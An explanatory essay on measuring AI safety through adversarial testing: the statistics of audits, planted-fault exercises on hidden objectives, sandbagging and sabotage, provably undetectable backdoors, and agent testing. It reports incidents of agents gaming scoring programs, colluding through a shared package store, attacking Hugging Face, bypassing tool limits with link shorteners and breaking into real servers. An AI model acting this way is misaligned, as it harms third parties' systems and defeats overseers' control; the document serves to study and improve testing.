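In adversarial testing, testers deliberately look for inputs that cause failure, and usually use each result to choose the next input. How much this helps depends on whether the results contain hints about where the failures are. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. If the dials are silent, no strategy is better than trying the combinations in any order, which takes about half a million tries on average.

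Hardware engineers often know in advance where failures are most likely. A thermostat maker can test the hottest and coldest rooms the device is designed for, each with a fresh battery and a nearly flat one. If failure becomes steadily more likely as each condition approaches its limit, passing these four tests also covers the conditions in between. Thompson heated and cooled his chip to look for this kind of weakness, and the program that evolved NASA's antenna gave each design the score of its worst-performing simulated copy.

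Tests at extreme temperatures would miss the thermostat's fault at 25.5 °C, and prompts have no obvious extremes. Someone searching for a language model's failures therefore has to learn during the search which changes to a prompt make failure more likely.

If a search produces 50 failures from 1,000 prompts, that doesn't mean 5 percent of prompts in ordinary use would fail, because the testers picked prompts that seemed likely to fail. The rule of three doesn't apply either if the search produces no failures. According to Kaur, when an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the earlier replies, they count as a single trial.

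### When a failed search is good evidence

Let q₁ be the probability that a search succeeds on an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds on an acceptable one. A search can "succeed" on an acceptable model if the grader raises a false alarm, or if the failure it finds is too minor to matter.

A search fails on an unsafe model with probability 1 − q₁ and on an acceptable one with probability 1 − q₀. By Bayes' rule, a failed search therefore divides the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). The base-2 logarithm expresses this evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds:

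log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

Suppose the search succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 on an unsafe model and q₀ = 0.1 on a safe one. A failed search then provides log₂(0.9/0.1) = 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. An assessor who started with even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10 percent. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a failed search provides log₂(0.1/0.1) = 0 bits, because the search fails on one model in ten whether or not the model is safe.

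| q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from one failed search | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 6.49 bits | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.32 bits | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.85 bits | 36% |

Eliminating the last few false alarms adds little to the evidence from a failed search, while raising q₁ from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles that evidence. Kaur calculates that a tester trying to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get 3.17 bits of evidence. A discriminating search can therefore exceed the limit on how much evidence random samples without failures can provide.

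AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways to override the safeguards of every system they tested, though this was taking them longer for some models and kinds of request. If experts always succeed eventually, q₀ is as high as q₁, and success alone doesn't distinguish a well-protected model from a badly protected one, but the time they need might. A search limited to ten hours could have a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1 even if an unlimited one would succeed every time.

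Repeated searches each add their full evidence only if they are independent. In Kaur's example, a search has a 0.9 chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model and a 0.1 chance in an acceptable one. Five searches that find nothing provide 15.85 bits, provided that each starts from scratch with different people or a different random seed and no shared information. Suppose that 5 percent of unsafe models have a flaw that this kind of search can never find. The average q₁ can still be 0.9, but all five searches will find nothing in at least 5 percent of unsafe models and in 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of acceptable ones. Together they provide log₂(0.59/0.05), or about 3.6 bits, compared with 3.17 bits from a single search.

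### Measuring a search with planted faults

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the search on models they know to be unsafe, such as ones with a deliberately planted flaw. If the search finds the flaw in 18 of 20 such models, the estimate is 0.9, but the testers can be 95 percent confident only that q₁ is at least 0.72. If q₀ is 0.1, using 0.72 instead of 0.9 reduces the evidence from a failed search to about 1.7 bits. Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that the comparison models are acceptable. An upper bound on q₀ is enough, because too high a value only makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

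In a 2025 exercise of this kind, cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to earn high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) described an automated auditor, built on a language model, that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

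Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests, in four ways, and trained the resulting 56 models not to admit to them. An automated auditor questioned each model in 16 runs and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that further work could improve these results.

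Success depended heavily on the behaviour. Giving the auditor conversations produced by Anthropic's tool Petri helped with one behaviour and hurt with another:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat and Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information that could harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

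A single q₁ for "the audit" would therefore mislead. If q₀ were 0.1, a failed search using chat alone would provide 3.85 bits of evidence against the animal behaviour but only 0.29 bits against excessive agreement. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the exercise provides no estimate of q₀.

Two other exercises included harmless models, with opposite results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, and gave three harmless models odd habits to mislead the investigators. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models, then flagged all three harmless ones and one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and more access, they also identified the second sandbagger, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

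Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and tested them alongside two harmless ones. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to classify the five models, and got them all right. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. So q₁ depends on how people read the results as well as on how they search.

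Part of the difference between these exercises is that Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide, while the team in the sandbagging exercise was trying to fool the investigators. Both exercises are also tiny. Finding three saboteurs out of three supports only a claim that q₁ is at least 37 percent, and two harmless models without a false alarm show only that q₀ is at most 78 percent. (Coin flips would classify all five correctly just once in 32 attempts, though, so the researcher probably wasn't guessing.)

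It is unclear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so flaws that are spread more widely may be harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues note that a team trying to fool investigators may plant flaws that are harder to detect than accidental ones.

*AuditBench* provides the best evidence that a flaw's origin matters. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models prepared in the easiest of the four ways and 22.2 percent on those prepared in the hardest way, with the same 14 behaviours in each group. If changing how a flaw is planted can more than halve q₁, then q₁ could plausibly differ as much for a flaw that arose naturally. It would be lower still if the model recognised the audit and behaved better, and testers wouldn't notice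 this if the reference models couldn't do the same.

Developers could also run the search on old models in which people have since found natural flaws, such as the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. These flaws may be easier to find than the ones still hidden, because people have already found them.

### Estimating how many failures remain

Two teams that search the same model independently can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags.

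Suppose one team finds 40 different failures and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all failures, its 40 findings imply a total of

40 × 30/12 = 100.

Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 remain. A version corrected for small samples, (41 × 31)/13 − 1, gives a total of 97. The standard error is about 16, so the total could easily be 80 or 115 even if all the assumptions hold.

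The main assumption, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, is that every member of the population is equally likely to be sampled. This is rarely true of failures. Suppose the model has 300 failures, of which 60 are easy to find and 240 are hard. The first team finds 30 easy ones and 10 hard ones, and the second finds 24 easy ones and 6 hard ones. If they search independently, they should have about 12 easy failures in common and almost no hard ones. The counts are again 40, 30 and 12, so the estimate is again 100, a third of the true number.

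Shared methods make this worse. If both teams learned from the same guides, use the same tools and think of the same subjects, they will find the same failures, and the large overlap will make the search look nearly complete. In the extreme case, the estimate covers only the failures that their common methods can reach. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) identifies dependence between lists as the method's known weakness, and notes that the estimate always depends on an assumption the data cannot test.

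Some errors inflate the estimate instead. If 6 of the second team's 30 findings are false alarms that the first team didn't report, removing them lowers the estimate to 40 × 24/12 = 80. The teams also have to decide when two prompts expose the same failure. If they count every wording separately, they will find almost no overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

Software engineers have long used the method despite these problems. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch and applied the method to 13 review sessions. Auditors of language-model security have used it too. The method seems most useful as a warning. A small overlap between the failures that capable teams find is good evidence that many remain undiscovered, while a large overlap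 may only mean that the teams think alike. Neither result shows how often the remaining failures would occur in use.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A malicious developer can build a model in which nothing guides a search toward the inputs that cause failure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company can add a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the program's decision when an application is slightly altered in a certain way. It could then sell customers the alteration that gets their loan approved.

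Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. This holds even if the tester can query both versions and choose each query based on earlier answers. For tests that only query the model, q₁ and q₀ are therefore practically equal, and a failed search is no evidence against the backdoor.

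The theorem assumes that the tester has limited computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every input. It also needs a cryptographic assumption. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the existence of one-way functions is enough. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much everyday cryptography also depends on their existence.

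A clean random sample still gives a valid estimate of the average failure rate for a model with a backdoor. The inputs that activate the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary use, or testers would find them, so they hardly change that rate. But the bank would be wrong to conclude from a low average that nobody can make the program fail.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors, for certain simple kinds of network, that stay hidden even from testers who can read every weight. Testers can instead check each input as it arrives, without finding the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved that this can work if computing power is unlimited, the trigger is random and the backdoor changes the program's output on few enough inputs. They also found that, under cryptographic assumptions, it can be infeasible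 for programs in general with realistic computing power.

A common objection is that these results concern a malicious trainer, while most developers want their models to be safe. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers how far the results apply to a model that learns, through ordinary training, to behave well only until it sees signs that training is over. No adversary designs such a model, and ARC thinks it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction behind its impossibility result. Developers can also observe the whole training process, whereas the tester in the theorem doesn't have the secret key. But ARC warns that trained networks are already hard for people to interpret, so less precise concealment is much more plausible.

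Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a malicious trainer who can tamper only with the labels of the training examples can't plant a backdoor with the one-sided secrecy of cryptography. If a model can learn from a set of labelled examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

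The defender in that proof already has examples of the trigger, which a tester is still searching for. Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make those examples hard to obtain.

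## Testing agents whose actions change what they meet next

Testers can sample or search for prompts before they run a language model. When the model is an agent, which acts through tools over many steps, they can do this only for the first input. The agent's actions help determine its later inputs, so two agents given the same task can end up in very different situations.

### The feedback loop

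Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. At step 40, the agent renames a column from "surname" to "last_name". At step 200, a billing program that still uses the old name fails, and its error message becomes the agent's next input. An agent that left the column alone would never have received that message, so tests collected from that agent's work wouldn't include it.

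For single prompts, the failure rate is the sum of D(x) × f(x), where D(x) is the share of prompts that are x and f(x) is the chance of failing on x. Only f(x) depends on the model. For an agent, D(x) is the share of steps spent in situation x, which also depends on the agent because its actions affect what it meets next. Even a complete and accurate record of the situations an old version met may therefore be the wrong test for a new version.

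Small failure rates per step also add up. If an agent has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 percent.

The true figure can be much higher if one slip makes others more likely. Suppose the agent saves a file in the wrong folder once in 10,000 steps. This does no harm in itself, but the agent then keeps running into missing files, and its chance of failing rises to 1 in 100 per step for the rest of the episode. Its chance of failing within 1,000 steps is then about 9.5 percent. A tester who sampled steps only from episodes without misplaced files would measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per step and predict a 1 percent chance of failing over the same 1,000 steps.

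In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for programs that learn to copy an expert, such as a human driver. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations that the expert gets into. After its first mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case everything it does from then on is wrong. In an episode of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 causes T bad steps, one at step 2 causes T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

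ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

so doubling the length of an episode roughly quadruples it. (Ross and Bagnell use the simpler and looser limit T²ε.) With ε at 1 in 100,000 and T at 1,000, the expected number is about 5, compared with 0.01 if each mistake stood alone. About 99 percent of episodes would still contain no mistakes, but the others would contain some 500 bad steps each.

If a program can recover, so that one mistake never does more harm than u bad steps, the limit falls to u × T × ε, which is 0.1 for u = 10. But ε must then be the error rate in situations that the program itself creates, which testers can measure only by letting it run.

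### Counting episodes instead of steps

The steps of an episode aren't independent tests, so an agent that completes a 1,000-step episode without failing has passed one test of whether it can do so. By the rule of three, 3,000 episodes without a failure support an upper limit of one failed episode in 1,000, however many steps each episode has.

Such a sample takes a lot of running time when episodes are long. At 20 hours each, 3,000 episodes take 60,000 hours, which is about seven years for one copy of the agent or 60 hours for 1,000 copies running in parallel. The same 60,000 hours would be enough for 600,000 six-minute tasks, which would give a ceiling of 1 in 200,000.

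*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds of this kind for programs that control simulated robots. It assumes a buyer who can run the controller but can't inspect it. Each episode starts from a fresh random state, so nothing carries over from the previous one, and it counts as a failure if the robot fails to complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. To show with 90 percent confidence that a controller fails in at most 5 percent of episodes, the buyer needs 45 episodes without a failure, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. If there is one failure, the buyer needs 77 episodes in total, and if there are ten, 306.

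Defining failure over the whole episode can change whether a controller passes. The best of four controllers for a simulated car failed at its task in 1.6 percent of 10,000 episodes and exceeded the safety budget in 3.0 percent. Either figure alone would have met the 5 percent limit. But 4.6 percent of episodes had at least one of the two problems, which put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5.1 percent, so the controller didn't qualify.

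GS and colleagues also added noise to the robots' sensors and movements. For another simulated robot, the best controller failed in 2.9 percent of episodes without noise and 3.0 percent with 10 percent noise in its movements. With only 5 percent noise in its sensor readings, it failed in 38.9 percent. They tested nine combinations of noise levels and made each bound stricter so that all nine would hold at once with 90 percent confidence. The bounds apply only to the levels tested, so claims about levels in between again need interpolation. They also apply only to the simulator, so a buyer still has to show that the simulator behaves like the place where the robot will work.

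### Simulating an office agent's tools

Building a realistic simulator is harder for an agent that works with a company's files, programs and websites. Williams and colleagues say that testers can rarely reconstruct everything outside the conversation that affected the original work, but that letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead could cause the damage the testers are trying to predict.

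Their solution was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex. All came from cases in which they had the complete state of the code. At the chosen point in each record, the new model took over, and whenever it called a tool, the simulator, GPT-5.4, supplied the reply. The simulator had four aids:

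- the original record, so that it could repeat the real reply to an identical call, including temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands that needed no network
- a database of earlier tool calls and replies from other conversations
- read-only access to network services, to see what a request would probably have returned

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same work, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulation in 11.6 percent of cases without the aids and 49.5 percent with all four, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own work, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones.

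This result is impressive for such complicated work, but the same model served as both judge and simulator, and a stronger judge might notice more. The researchers had also improved the prompts for both roles over eight rounds. More importantly, they note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A simulator is therefore probably least reliable where a new agent behaves most differently, which is also where testers have the most to learn.

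### When isolated agents found each other

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got into a situation that no test of a single agent could have produced. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents' work in a shared store of software packages. One agent started a message board there. About 1,200 agents joined it and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI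 models. According to METR, their main aim was to find out how the scoring program worked.

If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, some 1 to 6 percent of the agents joined the board. This percentage is misleading as a failure rate for single agents, because most of those who took part did so because others already had. The 700 attackers are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones. The usual upper bound on the failure rate after a run of clean episodes would have been just as misleading, since it assumes independent episodes and these agents were reading each other's messages.

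A test could have found this behaviour beforehand only by running many agents at once for days, with impossible tasks and a shared service they could communicate through. More single-agent episodes would not have helped. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

### Counting failures on the real internet

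Agents that work alone can also do unexpected things. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

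A list of cases doesn't show how often such things happen. Anthropic has published more figures about an earlier and more serious group of incidents, in which Claude broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six such runs in July, and Anthropic's follow-up in September added a seventh. The company also recreated one of the scenarios in a simulation and measured how often its models took severely harmful actions there. These figures give very different rates:

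| What Anthropic counted | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs that might have had internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated scenario, Claude Mythos 5 | not stated | about 80% |
| Simulated scenario, two newer models | not stated | about 30% |

The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the larger collection includes a lot of unrelated work. It also includes logs from helper agents, so a transcript isn't always a complete episode. The simulation shows that the rates are low because the situation was rare, not because Claude was unlikely to misbehave in it. A change in how people use the agent could make the situation common.

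Anthropic says it did not foresee these incidents from its pre-release tests. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. In the incidents, the prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude could attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that protect released products.

Suppose the failure requires all five of these conditions: a prompt that denies internet access, an open connection, no solution in the exercise, no stated limits and no safeguards. Six tests can cover every pair of settings for five yes-or-no conditions, but they could easily miss the only combination in which the failure can occur. Testing all 32 combinations would be easy. Thinking of the five conditions is harder, and Anthropic could hardly have listed an open connection when it didn't know the connection was open.

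### Testing without the internet

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that after the October review, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The measure will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

Testing offline protects other people's systems but excludes part of the input space. Real websites change, break, require payment and refuse requests, and several of the October cases began with a refusal. An offline copy can include only the obstacles that its builders thought of or recorded. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

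Offline tests also can't fully show what an agent does when it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated scenario, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show whether they would have made the same judgement on the real internet, or whether they would have acted differently if they had doubts.

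Recordings of real incidents can fill part of this gap. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the target was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, which looked reassuring, but the same method showed that this was luck, because the model carried on in most of the reruns.

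### How driverless cars limit what they meet

Makers of driverless cars face a similar problem, because a car's driving affects what other drivers do next. They partly address this by limiting where and when the car drives. A company can choose a city, map its streets and keep its cars off the road in snow. It can add another city or motorways later, when it has evidence about them.

The remaining conditions still take a lot of driving to test. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance is

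3/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required 275 million miles. The calculation of that distance treats every mile as an independent draw from the same distribution, so miles in sunny suburbs wouldn't count as evidence about icy mountain roads.

Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, that distance would only be enough to establish that the death rate was below 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate. Less severe outcomes are common enough to compare directly. In a 2025 study of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas.

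It is more reasonable to treat a car's miles as separate tests than an agent's steps. A car that brakes too hard disturbs traffic for a minute or two, but the next junction is usually unaffected. A file that an agent deletes at step 40 is still missing at step 900. A car can also detect heavy rain with a sensor and pull over, while an agent often has to work out from ambiguous text whether it has left its permitted domain. Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it had left its permitted domain, but explained it away.

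### Limiting an agent's tools

A company can narrow an agent's surroundings in much the same way. Take an agent that handles refunds for a shop. It can look up an order, refund up to £50 once per order, or pass the customer to a person, and a separate program enforces these limits. Whatever a customer writes, the shop can't lose more than £50 on any order. This guarantee depends only on the small program that checks the requests, not on the language model, and engineers can test that program or prove it correct by ordinary methods.

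The limits bound the agent's actions again, but customers can still write anything, so the shop needs a sample of episodes to estimate how often the agent refunds the wrong people. The episodes are short, and nearly independent if the shop clears the agent's memory after each one. The shop can feasibly run 3,000 of them, and because refunds are capped, it can accept a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on that error rate.

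Such limits fail when a tool can do more than its designers had in mind. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages using only their permission to install packages, and Claude used link shorteners to get around the limits of its fetching tool. General-purpose agents are much harder to restrict, because one that can write and run programs can make itself a new tool at any step. The company can then learn little about what the agent can do from a list of approved tools, and has to rely on the sandbox, the barrier that separates the agent's computer from everything else.

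A sandbox is at least ordinary software that engineers can inspect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its own sandbox to reach outside resources. The company did find several sandboxes that people had set up wrongly, and models had made use of the mistakes.
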